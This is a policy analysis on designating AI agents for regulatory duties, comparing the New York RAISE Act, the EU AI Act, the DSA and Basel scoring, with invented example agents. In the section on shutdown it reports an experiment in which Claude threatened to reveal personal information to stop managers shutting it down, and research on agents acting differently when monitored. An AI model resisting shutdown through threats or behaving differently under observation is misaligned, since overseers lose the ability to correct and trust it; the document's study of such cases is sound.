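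Other writers prefer to keep a trigger based on the model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that training compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model, is fairly easy to measure and automatically exempts small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it will stay easy to measure, because the law has to say whether, for example, failed training runs or the generation of synthetic data count. The disagreement they predict has already begun. The European Commission counts synthetic data generation, while New York's definition mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but not synthetic data, so the same model could have different compute totals under the two definitions.

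The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes that a federal standards body maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities. This would track risk more closely than spending or compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one.

### New York's revenue test

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets thresholds for both the model and the company. The original version covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), reserves the heaviest duties for a "large frontier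 developer", which is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Four invented companies show how the test works.

| Company | Largest model it has trained | Group revenue | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer with two subsidiaries | 3 × 10^26 operations | $550 million | Yes |
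| A start-up that spends $3 billion of investors' money a year on AI research | 3 × 10^26 operations | $60 million | No |
| A software group with many small models | 6 × 10^25 operations | $20 billion | No |
| A seller of purchasing agents that run on another firm's model | None | $4 billion | No |

The start-up would have some lighter duties in New York, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule would cover it fully. Neither test covers the seller of purchasing agents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other firms' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the New York Act.

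Revenue is a practical indicator because accountants already audit it and, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, the $500 million figure matches California's. But revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford the duties than to how dangerous its AI is, since a supermarket chain would meet the threshold on grocery sales alone.

The Act selects companies by a test rather than by an official's decision. Companies that meet the test must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, and an office in the state's financial regulator publishes a list of those that have filed. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Covering internal use is an advantage of regulating the company, because a rule for agent products could miss an agent that a developer runs only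 for its own research.

For agents, the biggest problem with designating only model developers is that it misses companies that sell agents built on someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading developers to build and control most widely used systems for the foreseeable future, which would keep this gap small. But a business can already buy access to a model and build its own agent, and a purchasing agent needs sensible payment limits regardless of who trained its model. A proposal in Lawfare for a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers has the same limitation.

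### What papers on agents under EU law conclude

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, so an agent and the model inside it can have different providers with different duties. The agent's duties depend on the field it works in, what it does to outside systems and whose rights it affects, not on its internal design.

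Nannini and colleagues think that the legislature deliberately avoided a separate category for agents and that the existing rules already address most of the risks in principle. They advise providers to start by listing everything an agent does to the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An authority could build good indicators from such a list. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

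Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more pessimistic, arguing that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when people deploy agents. The model's developer has the technical knowledge but cannot foresee every combination of tools, while the business that uses the agent knows the setting but much less about the model. They would still keep some duties at the model level, because fixing a model once so that it doesn't reproduce private training data is more reliable than asking every agent builder to prevent it.

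EU rules partly address this lack of shared knowledge. The voluntary code of practice for model providers calls for testing systemic-risk models together with tools and scaffolds. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, if a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the original provider must supply documentation and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way, so a sentence in the documentation could leave the other company without this help.

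*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the distinction between the provider and the user of a system collapses when an agent combines several components. That seems too strong, since someone still sells the agent and someone still uses it, though it can be hard to divide the blame between them. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, draw a sharper line. They define a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had elicited the material.

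### Why the agent product is the best compromise

Harm depends most directly on the deployment, but no authority could examine every deployment. Spending one hour a year on each of 200,000 deployments would take about 125 full-time staff. The provider of an agent product makes many of the important choices for all its customers, including the tools, the default permissions and the points at which the agent asks for approval. The provider can often keep the logs as well.

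To stop a company from avoiding designation by splitting its product into several, an authority should count all of the company's agents that run on the same model together. It should also treat an agent that a company builds for its own use as a product, and it should be able to designate a single deployment that could do great harm alone, such as an agent that runs a power grid. Duties to protect a model from theft or to test it for dangerous capabilities should stay with the model's developer, because the seller of an agent often has no access to the model's parameters.

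The main weakness is that customers can change the product's settings after they buy it. A provider might ship an agent that asks for approval before every payment, and most customers might turn that feature off in the first week. The indicators therefore have to measure how people use the product as well as how the provider configured it.

### A profile of agency

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, efficacy is the power to change the surroundings, goal complexity is how elaborate a plan the agent can pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. The paper rates each dimension from 0 to 5 and gives four examples.

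| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The examples show why autonomy should not be the only indicator. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but can affect only a game of Go. Generality can also mislead, because the car does fewer kinds of work than either language model but is the only one of the four systems that can injure someone in a collision.

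The efficacy rating combines an agent's degree of control with the type of environment, which can be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that a person has to turn the agent's output into action. An agent that pays invoices fits none of these types well, because it moves real money without a human intermediary but never touches a physical object. Many business agents are like this, so a regulator would need to add a fourth type for direct action on live computer systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the ratings are only a starting point.

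An agent's profile depends on its setup. Access to tools or a longer memory can raise several ratings even if the underlying model stays the same, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) also lists memory among the attributes of agents it collects from 21 scholarly works. Memory does not need its own indicator, because its main effect is to let an agent pursue longer plans.

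### From ratings to counts

A provider and an authority could argue for months over whether an agent's autonomy is "intermediate" or "high". *Mind The Gap* even rejects the idea that autonomy comes in levels. Counting actions avoids much of this argument. The table lists one suggested quantity for each of the four dimensions and three more inspired by the Basel categories.

| What to measure | Countable quantity | Who could report it | Closest existing requirement |
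|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Share of a year's consequential actions that no person approved in advance | Product provider, with checks on customers | Annex XIII considers a model's autonomy |
| Efficacy | Number and value of actions that nobody can easily undo | Product provider, confirmed by banks and other recipients | None in the regimes compared so far |
| Goal complexity | Longest task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes reliably | Independent tester | Model tests under the EU code of practice |
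| Generality | Number of fields in which customers use the agent regularly | Product provider | Annex XIII considers how many tasks a model can do |
| Dependence | Organisations that use the agent for a critical function and could not replace it within a week | Customers | Registers under DORA, for finance only |
| Connections | Share of actions that another agent triggers | Product provider | The EU code lists coordination failures between AI systems as a source of risk |
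| Difficulty of shutting down | Hours needed to stop the agent and return its work to people | Customers, after a drill | None in the regimes compared so far |

A working data collection system exists only for dependence, and it covers one industry. Annex XIII and the EU code deal mainly with model capabilities, so they do not produce a yearly count of agents' actions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring goal complexity by the length of the tasks an agent can reliably complete, compared with the time people need. This is essentially METR's time horizon, which is a better indicator of goal complexity than of autonomy.

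The three Basel-inspired indicators concern an agent's place in the economy. Dependence matters when thousands of clinics would have to cancel appointments if one scheduling agent stopped. Connections matter because errors can pass from agent to agent. If ten agents handle each order in turn with 99% accuracy and nobody checks in between, only about 90% of orders come through without a mistake.

The time needed to shut an agent down corresponds to Basel's complexity category, which reflects how hard a bank is to wind up. Stopping the software may take a minute, but finding staff who still know how to draw up a hospital's rota could take days, and only a drill would reveal that.

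### What usage data already show

Companies can already measure part of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, or individual requests by a model to use a tool, from customers using the company's programming interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible.

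Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer, so the count is of little use unless an authority also records how much is at stake. The company used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when there was none. The true share of calls with a person involved may therefore be lower than 73%.

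The same data show that more autonomy does not always mean more risk. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave automated checks of computer systems an average of 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving reactive chemicals around laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An authority that looked only at autonomy would designate the low-risk monitoring tool before the one that handles chemicals.

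Approval rates alone are hard to interpret as a measure of human oversight. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Many experienced users seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. Providers should therefore report interruptions too, because an indicator based on approvals alone would not distinguish users who watch closely from those who aren't watching.

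Working time is a worse indicator. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A faster model shortens a turn without increasing supervision. Anthropic offers a mode that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 40-minute turn to as little as 16 minutes.

The study also shows that Anthropic can measure its own agent better than the agents its customers build. For Claude Code, it can follow a whole session, and a later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. For customers' agents, it has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It cannot see whether an employee reviews the result later, or whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place. If a law required these figures only from model developers, regulators would get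 poor data about other companies' agents.

These are one company's figures from a short period, and software engineering made up almost half of the tool calls. The sample also counts calls, so a programming agent that edits 400 files weighs far more than an agent that makes one large payment. The study shows that such measurement is possible, but regulators should not base thresholds on it.

### How far does the banking analogy hold?

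Basel measures only the damage a bank's failure would cause, but an agent's autonomy can also make harm more likely. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives one reason: with less human oversight, an agent has more room to misread what its user wants. The expected loss from an agent's mistakes in a year is roughly:

expected loss = actions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches in time × average loss per uncaught error

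Suppose the bill-paying agent makes 100,000 payments a year and gets one in a thousand wrong. If a person catches nine out of ten errors, 10 wrong payments go through, and at €500 each they cost €5,000. If the owner then removes the approval step and raises the payment limit, so that the average wrong payment is €5,000, all 100 errors go through and cost €500,000. The chance that an error takes effect and the average loss per error have each grown tenfold, so the expected loss has grown a hundredfold. A measure of impact alone would capture only the increase in the loss per error.

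The effect of removing human approval depends on what share of errors the approver catches. If a tired employee clicks "yes" 300 times a day and catches only two errors in ten, removing the step raises the number of uncaught errors by a quarter. Work can also improve while supervision decreases. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures do not show that supervision was useless, because the models, the product and the users' skill may all have changed in those months.

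Basel's bank scores can leave out the probability of failure because ordinary capital rules address it at every bank. AI agents have no equivalent, since the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only to certain uses. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, for example, an agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also judges creditworthiness. If designation also left out the probability of failure, many business agents would face no specific check on how likely they are to fail. An authority can instead count unapproved actions, which leave records. It does not have to estimate each agent's probability of failure, which would invite the kind of legal challenge that MetLife won.

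Unlike banks, agents can also do much of their harm while they are still running. Dependence on an agent makes an outage more disruptive, and it also makes people reluctant to switch the agent off when it is making mistakes. If a hospital's only scheduling agent starts double-booking operating theatres, the hospital has to either keep using a faulty schedule or go without one.

Outages and wrong actions also need different indicators. An agent's market share is informative for outages, as it is for banks, because competitors can more easily take over the customers of a small provider. For wrong actions, the absolute number matters more, because ten thousand mistaken payments cost the victims the same however many payments other agents make.

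## What obligations should designation bring for AI agents?

Designation should bring duties that make an agent's mistakes rarer, smaller or easier to stop. The strongest candidates are limits on what the agent may do, human approval for large irreversible actions and a tested way to shut it down. The three existing regimes are only a partial guide because they address failing banks, harmful content and dangerous model capabilities.

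### Duties and fines under the three regimes

A G-SIB must hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets depending on its bucket. The Financial Stability Board (2025) lists three further sets of requirements. The bank needs enough capital and long-term debt, at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, for its investors rather than taxpayers to bear the losses if it fails. It also needs a plan for winding up the whole group, and senior regulators regularly review whether the plan would work. Finally, supervisors expect more of its risk management, internal controls and data systems.

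A very large platform or search engine must assess the risks of its service every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. It must also give researchers access to some of its data. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and check whether the company's countermeasures work, while other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of advertisements. The Commission designated ChatGPT weeks after OpenAI announced that it would let advertisers place ads there across Europe.

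The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, set out in *Article 55*, a copy of the legal text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They must evaluate the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

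| | Basel | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main extra duties | Capital, loss-absorbing debt, resolution planning, stricter supervision | Risk assessment and reduction, audits, data access, advertising repository | Model evaluation, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Payment to the supervisor | Depends on national law | Annual fee of up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | None |
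| Maximum fine | Depends on national law | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Do duties rise in steps? | Yes, for capital | No | No |

The Basel Committee cannot fine anyone, but a bank that draws on its extra capital faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the AI Act's maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters a great deal for small companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €600 million under the DSA and €300 million under the AI Act. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million risks up to €1.2 million under the DSA but €15 million, or three-quarters of its turnover, under the AI Act. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose a fine that large on the start-up.

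Of the three models, only Basel's duties rise in steps with the score. *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade* (Qi, 2025) reports that the five Chinese global systemically important banks are in three buckets, which carry capital surcharges of 2%, 1.5% and 1%. Google Search has three times as many EU users as Bing, but both have the same DSA duties.

### Does the duty fit the reason for designation?

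A duty fits if it reduces the risk that led to the designation. The Basel duties fit fairly well, since extra capital makes a bank's failure less likely and a resolution plan should make it less damaging. The DSA's advertising repository fits a service that can influence millions of people, but it would not help prevent a purchasing agent from ordering 10,000 chairs instead of 100.

Current rules for agents can fail the test too. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer-service agent that issues refunds is normally subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act, unless it also plays a part in credit or insurance decisions. Telling customers they are dealing with an AI system is reasonable, but it does not prevent a wrong refund.

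Röttger and colleagues similarly asked whether duties written mainly for dangerous capabilities would reduce the harms of wide use, such as political bias, when models are designated partly for their reach. They examined the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with Article 55, and found most of its duties general enough to cover both kinds of harm. For example, a provider could report its tests for bias alongside its tests for dangerous capabilities. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and protecting the model from theft mainly address dangerous capabilities.

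This shows what a provider could do under the code, but the code may not require it. In the final version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and wide reach is only a contributing characteristic. The provider of a popular but technically unremarkable model could therefore argue that its model's political bias does not qualify. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

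Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that designation based on reach would burden more providers, could distract from what some people consider the gravest risks, and would require regulators to have expertise in social harms as well as technical ones.

### What the EU code requires for autonomy

The code suits designation for autonomy better than designation for reach, because it treats autonomy as a source of risk. The European Commission's guidance on agents points to the relevant passages. Companies that sign the code must consider whether a model can operate autonomously and plan over long periods, which tools it can use, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. They must test the model with tools and a scaffold like those they expect it to have once deployed. If new tools undermine a company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, the company must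 reassess the model before releasing the change.

The code refers to agents most directly in a list of techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identification, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. The techniques are examples of safeguards, so a provider can choose others.

The code's larger limitation is that it applies to providers of models, not providers of AI systems. A model's provider has an explicit duty to monitor the model inside products that it supplies or uses itself. If a wholesaler builds a purchasing agent on the same model, the wholesaler has no duties under the code, and the model's provider may hear about problems only through feedback or news reports.

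### Seven duties for agents

A deployer is the business that puts an agent to work. Some of the duties in the table come from the code or from Nannini and colleagues' advice to agent providers, and others extend existing law. The insurance proposal goes back to 2020, when the European Parliament called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal on AI liability and later withdrew that proposal.

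| Duty | Proposer or closest precedent | Indicator it answers to | Who would carry it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Nannini and colleagues | Number and value of irreversible actions | Agent provider; deployer if it loosens them |
| Approval for irreversible actions | The AI Act's human-oversight rule for high-risk systems | Share of actions without approval | Agent provider builds the step; deployer supplies the people |
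| Tested means of shutdown | The AI Act's stop function for high-risk systems; resolution reviews for G-SIBs | Dependence and time needed to shut down | Agent provider and deployer |
| Activity logs | Nannini and colleagues | Share of actions without approval | Agent provider creates them; deployer keeps them |
| Agent identifiers | The EU code, as an optional safeguard | Share of actions that other agents trigger | Model developer under the code; preferably the agent provider |
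| Incident reports | Article 55 and the EU code | Unapproved and irreversible actions that cause harm | Model developer under the code; preferably the agent provider too |
| Liability cover | European Parliament, 2020 | Value of irreversible actions | Mainly the deployer |

**Limits on permissions** reduce harm most directly, because an agent cannot spend money it cannot access. Nannini and colleagues argue for enforcing the limits outside the model. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A minimum price built into the payment software would have prevented those losses, even if employees had persuaded the agent to charge less.

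Anthropic later improved the models and added a second AI agent as "CEO". Results in its own offices got much better, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Supervision by another AI agent is therefore a poor substitute for fixed limits. But tight limits make an agent less useful, so many deployers will want to relax them. A sensible rule would let them do so but make them responsible for the higher limit.

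**Approval for irreversible actions** works only if people have time to read what they approve. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need approval 16 times a day if 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. The law could also exempt actions below a minimum value, such as routine emails. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents, which companies design to work largely without people. That is a good argument against requiring approval for every step, but a much weaker one against requiring it 16 times a day.

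**A tested means of shutdown** should not depend on the agent's cooperation. In another Anthropic experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which agents behaved differently when they expected monitoring, so an unannounced shutdown drill would be better evidence than a scheduled one that the shutdown works. The drill should include the deployer's staff, who would have to take over the agent's work.

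**Activity logs** prevent little harm by themselves, but several other duties depend on them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that information about an incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider learns of it. Signatories must keep their incident records for at least five years. The AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is only six months, so an annual audit could find an error after the deployer has deleted the evidence. But storing logs for longer increases the privacy risk, because an agent that manages someone's email produces very sensitive logs.

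**Agent identifiers** would let a supplier see who is responsible for an order. Model identification, the code's example, is less useful because many companies may use the same model. If 500 companies run purchasing agents on it, a supplier who receives a false order needs to know which company's agent sent it.

**Incident reports** already have deadlines under the code. A model's provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which could be long after the event if another company built the agent. Agent providers should therefore have their own duty to report.

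A rule that requires reporting of serious incidents can also miss harm that accumulates. If an agent makes 10,000 wrong payments of €50 each, the total loss is €500,000, but each one may be too minor to report. Providers of designated agents should also report yearly totals, including errors that a bank or an employee caught in time.

**Liability cover** makes it more likely that victims receive compensation, and insurers can charge careless deployers more. Existing liability law leaves a gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues include among the laws that apply to agent providers, covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business, so a firm that loses money through a faulty purchasing agent would have to rely on its contract or on national law. Compulsory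 insurance is difficult to price because insurers have few past claims to work from.

### Graded duties or a single tier?

Graded duties reduce the jump in costs at each threshold. Suppose the full set of duties costs a provider €20 million a year. With a single tier, a provider just below the threshold saves €20 million a year by staying there. With four equal steps, staying just below the next step saves €5 million, so the provider has less reason to manipulate its figures or fight the decision in court.

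Grading also becomes more attractive as the number of designated companies grows. A single tier of heavy duties is tolerable for a dozen rich developers but much harder to justify for hundreds of companies of very different sizes. The chairs of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years.

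Each step between tiers needs a score accurate enough to justify it. Suppose an agent's score varies between measurements with a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent in the middle of a 100-point band would almost never be placed in the wrong band, but with 20-point bands this would happen about a third of the time. Time horizons are even less precise. If new tiers began at 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) would overlap all five tiers. Basel can support several buckets because banks already produce most of the figures for their accounts and supervisors check them.

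Capital requirements are also unusually easy to scale, since regulators can set them at 1% or 2%. A partly installed stop button would not be useful. Regulators could vary how often a provider runs shutdown drills or commissions audits, but this would only slightly reduce the jump in obligations at designation.

The EU code has some grading within its single legal tier. Providers define risk tiers for their models, describe the safeguards each tier requires and can strengthen security as capabilities grow. This avoids the need for an official score, but it gives companies much more control than banks have, since banks don't set the boundaries of their own buckets.

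For now, a single tier with duties that depend on the individual action would suit agents better. If only irreversible payments above €10,000 need approval, an agent that mostly buys stationery will rarely need it, while one that buys machinery will need it often. The burden then rises with the risk, and nobody has to calculate an overall score. Drills, audits and insurance would still make the burden jump at the threshold, but by less than if every duty applied in full to every designated agent.

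## How would the three designs classify the same AI agents?

The three designs would classify the same three agents differently. The agents and all their figures are invented for this comparison. A user threshold could cover only the most popular agent, while a Basel-style score would rank a little-known business agent far above that one. Under Annex XIII, the classification would depend largely on which criteria the official considered most important.

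Agent A is a consumer assistant with 60 million users in the EU. It books tables, fills in forms and pays bills, and it asks before it acts unless its user has turned that step off. Agent B runs business operations for 40,000 users at 3,000 companies. It reorders stock, schedules staff and corrects customer records without asking anyone. C is a model that anyone can download and use to build agents. Its developer keeps no record of who uses it or for what purpose.

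Suppose A and B each run on a model that their own provider trained, and that training took 8 × 10^24 operations for A, 3 × 10^24 for B and 4 × 10^24 for C. All three are below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the compute presumption does not settle their classification. If A ran on one of the leading developers' models instead, that model would probably already be in the systemic-risk class, whatever A did with it.

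### The user threshold

Agent A has a third more users than the DSA threshold requires, but the Commission could designate it only if it is an online platform or an online search engine. If A searches the web to answer questions, it resembles ChatGPT, and the Commission could classify it as a hybrid service too. If A only fills in forms and pays bills, it is probably neither a platform nor a search engine.

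A search function might not be enough either. If the Commission counted only people who use it, as it did for ChatGPT, three-quarters of A's users would have to search in an average month for A to reach the threshold. If only 70% did, the count would be 42 million and A would stay off the list.

B would need 1,125 times as many users to reach the DSA threshold, and it is not a platform or a search engine. C is not a service when a company runs it on its own computers. A website that distributes C might be a platform, but designating the website would not affect the agents that people build with C.

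### Annex XIII

Under the AI Act, the Commission would assess the models behind the agents. The table gives the main arguments on each side.

| Model | For designation | Against designation |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 60 million end-users | Usually acts only with approval; few business users; less capable than the leading models |
| B's model | Acts without approval; has tools that change company records | 3,000 business users and 40,000 end-users; smallest training run of the three |
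| C | May be able to plan and use tools for a long time alone | No registered users; modest training run; no evidence of how people use it |

B has less than a third of the 10,000 business users that would create a presumption of high market impact, and its training run counts against designation. The case for designating it therefore rests on its autonomy and tools, which the Commission says can be decisive. B's provider could reply that the criterion in the annex is the model's autonomy, whereas the lack of an approval step is a setting in the product, and adding that step would not change the model. But under the annex, the Commission must also consider the tools a model "has access to", and access depends on the product. The Commission probably has the better argument, though a court could disagree.

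The case for designating A rests on its reach, and could be weaker if only registered users count. In the text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the annex refers to "registered" end-users, but the matching recital omits "registered". If 40 million people used A without an account, its provider could argue that only the other 20 million count.

The user criteria don't apply to C, because they count only registered users, and fifty thousand companies could be running it without any of them being registered. But anyone, including the Commission, can download and test C without asking the developer for access. Good results on long tasks with tools would support designation, but until someone runs the tests, there is little evidence to judge by.

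B is the strongest candidate on these facts because the duties depend on autonomy. An official who cared more about how many people a model reaches could reasonably put A first.

### A Basel-style score

A Basel-style score needs totals for the whole sector. The table uses five equally weighted categories, with the Basel indicators simplified and adapted to agent products. An outside system counts as a connection if the agent can change records in it, and an organisation counts as having no fallback if it could not manage without the agent for a week. The points follow the formula for banks.

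| Category | Sector total | A | A's points | B | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU users | 500 million | 60 million | 1,200 | 40,000 | 1 |
| Unapproved actions a day | 200 million | 2 million | 100 | 50 million | 2,500 |
| Connections with write access | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Organisations without a fallback | 20,000 | 200 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Exchanges with other agents a day | 1,000 million | 10 million | 100 | 150 million | 1,500 |
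| Overall score | | | 310 | | 1,340 |

B scores more than four times as high as A, although it has less than a thousandth as many users. Both score above the Basel cut-off of 130, but this is weak evidence that either agent is systemically important, because the Basel Committee set that number for banks. If the Committee kept adding 100-point buckets, B would be in the thirteenth. A cut-off for agents would have to reflect how concentrated their market is.

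The score also gives every action the same weight. B's 50 million daily actions might mostly be changes to stock labels, while A's 2 million might all be bank transfers. Weighting actions by value would help, but it is hard to put a value on errors such as a wrongly cancelled hospital appointment.

C scores zero because nobody has any data on it, which also distorts the other scores. Suppose people's copies of C take 100 million unapproved actions a day. The true total would then be 300 million, and C should score about 667 from that category alone, more than twice A's overall score. B's score should be about 1,170. The Basel Committee warns of a milder version of this problem, in which one bank's correction to its data changes every bank's score because each bank's figures are part of the totals. But the Committee at least knows which banks are missing from its sample.

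### How much do the weights matter?

If the legislature gives users 60% of the weight and each of the other categories 10%, A's score rises to 755 and B's falls to about 670, putting A ahead. The scores are equal when users get about 57% of the weight. That is a lot of weight to give users in a regime about autonomy, but a legislature more worried about mass persuasion might choose it.

The change of order matters only at some cut-offs. At 130, both agents qualify under either set of weights. At 700, equal weights would select only B, and the user-heavy weights would select only A. Both companies would then know that the legislature's choice of weights would in effect decide which of them was regulated.

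Users account for 240 of A's 310 points. If the score left users out and weighted the other four categories equally, A would score 88 and fall below 130, while B would rise to 1,675. But giving users only about 4% of the weight would be enough to keep A above 130.

Definitions can also change the scores. The table counts a bank's payment system as one connection, however many of A's users pay through it. If every user's account counted separately, consumer assistants would have nearly all the connections. A's share of connections would be close to its 12% share of users, which would raise its overall score to about 540, while B's score would fall to about 1,100. Changing this line in the reporting instructions would affect A's score more than many changes to the weights would.

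### What happens when the whole sector grows?

If every figure in the table grew tenfold, neither score would change, even though B would take 500 million unapproved actions a day and, with the same error rate, make ten times as many mistakes. A could not have 600 million users in the EU, which has about 450 million people, but actions and connections have no such limit.

Tenfold growth would push every platform or search engine that now has between 4.5 million and 45 million users over the user threshold. B would still fall below it, with 400,000 users. The growth would matter more under Annex XIII, because B's 30,000 business users would be three times the number needed for the presumption of high market impact. But that presumption would settle only one of the seven criteria. If the developer of C trained a successor with ten times the compute, the new model would exceed 10^25 operations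 and normally enter the systemic-risk class without a Commission decision.

Banks grow slowly enough for a relative score to remain useful for a long time. Total exposures in the Basel Committee's sample grew by about 4.9% a year between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, and at that pace a tenfold increase would take 48 years. An AI sector could grow tenfold much sooner. For harms that add up, such as wrong payments, a score that stays the same during that growth is a serious fault. The user threshold has the opposite fault, because a fixed number can eventually bring in more services than the regulator can supervise properly.

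### How quickly would each design respond?

The table shows how long the existing regimes take. Its last column converts the delay into doublings of AI models' time horizon, assuming one doubling every 3.6 months, the pace reported by Kinniment and colleagues at METR.

| Case | Starting point | Next step | Delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, 2025 list | Bank data from the end of 2024 | Higher capital from 1 January 2027 | 24 months | 6.7 |
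| DSA, ChatGPT | User figure of 22 October 2025 | Extra duties by January 2027 | About 14 months | 4 |
| AI Act, compute presumption | Provider knows the model will qualify | Notice to the Commission | Up to 2 weeks | 0.1 |

The Basel dates come from the Financial Stability Board. If METR's doubling time held for those 24 months, a 27-hour time horizon would grow to about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A permission limit based on what an agent could do two years earlier might be useless.

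The number of doublings is less certain than the table suggests. The margin of just under 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would give between six and seven and a half doublings in 24 months. But the reanalysis could not test whether METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks. If they did, the true doubling time could be different.

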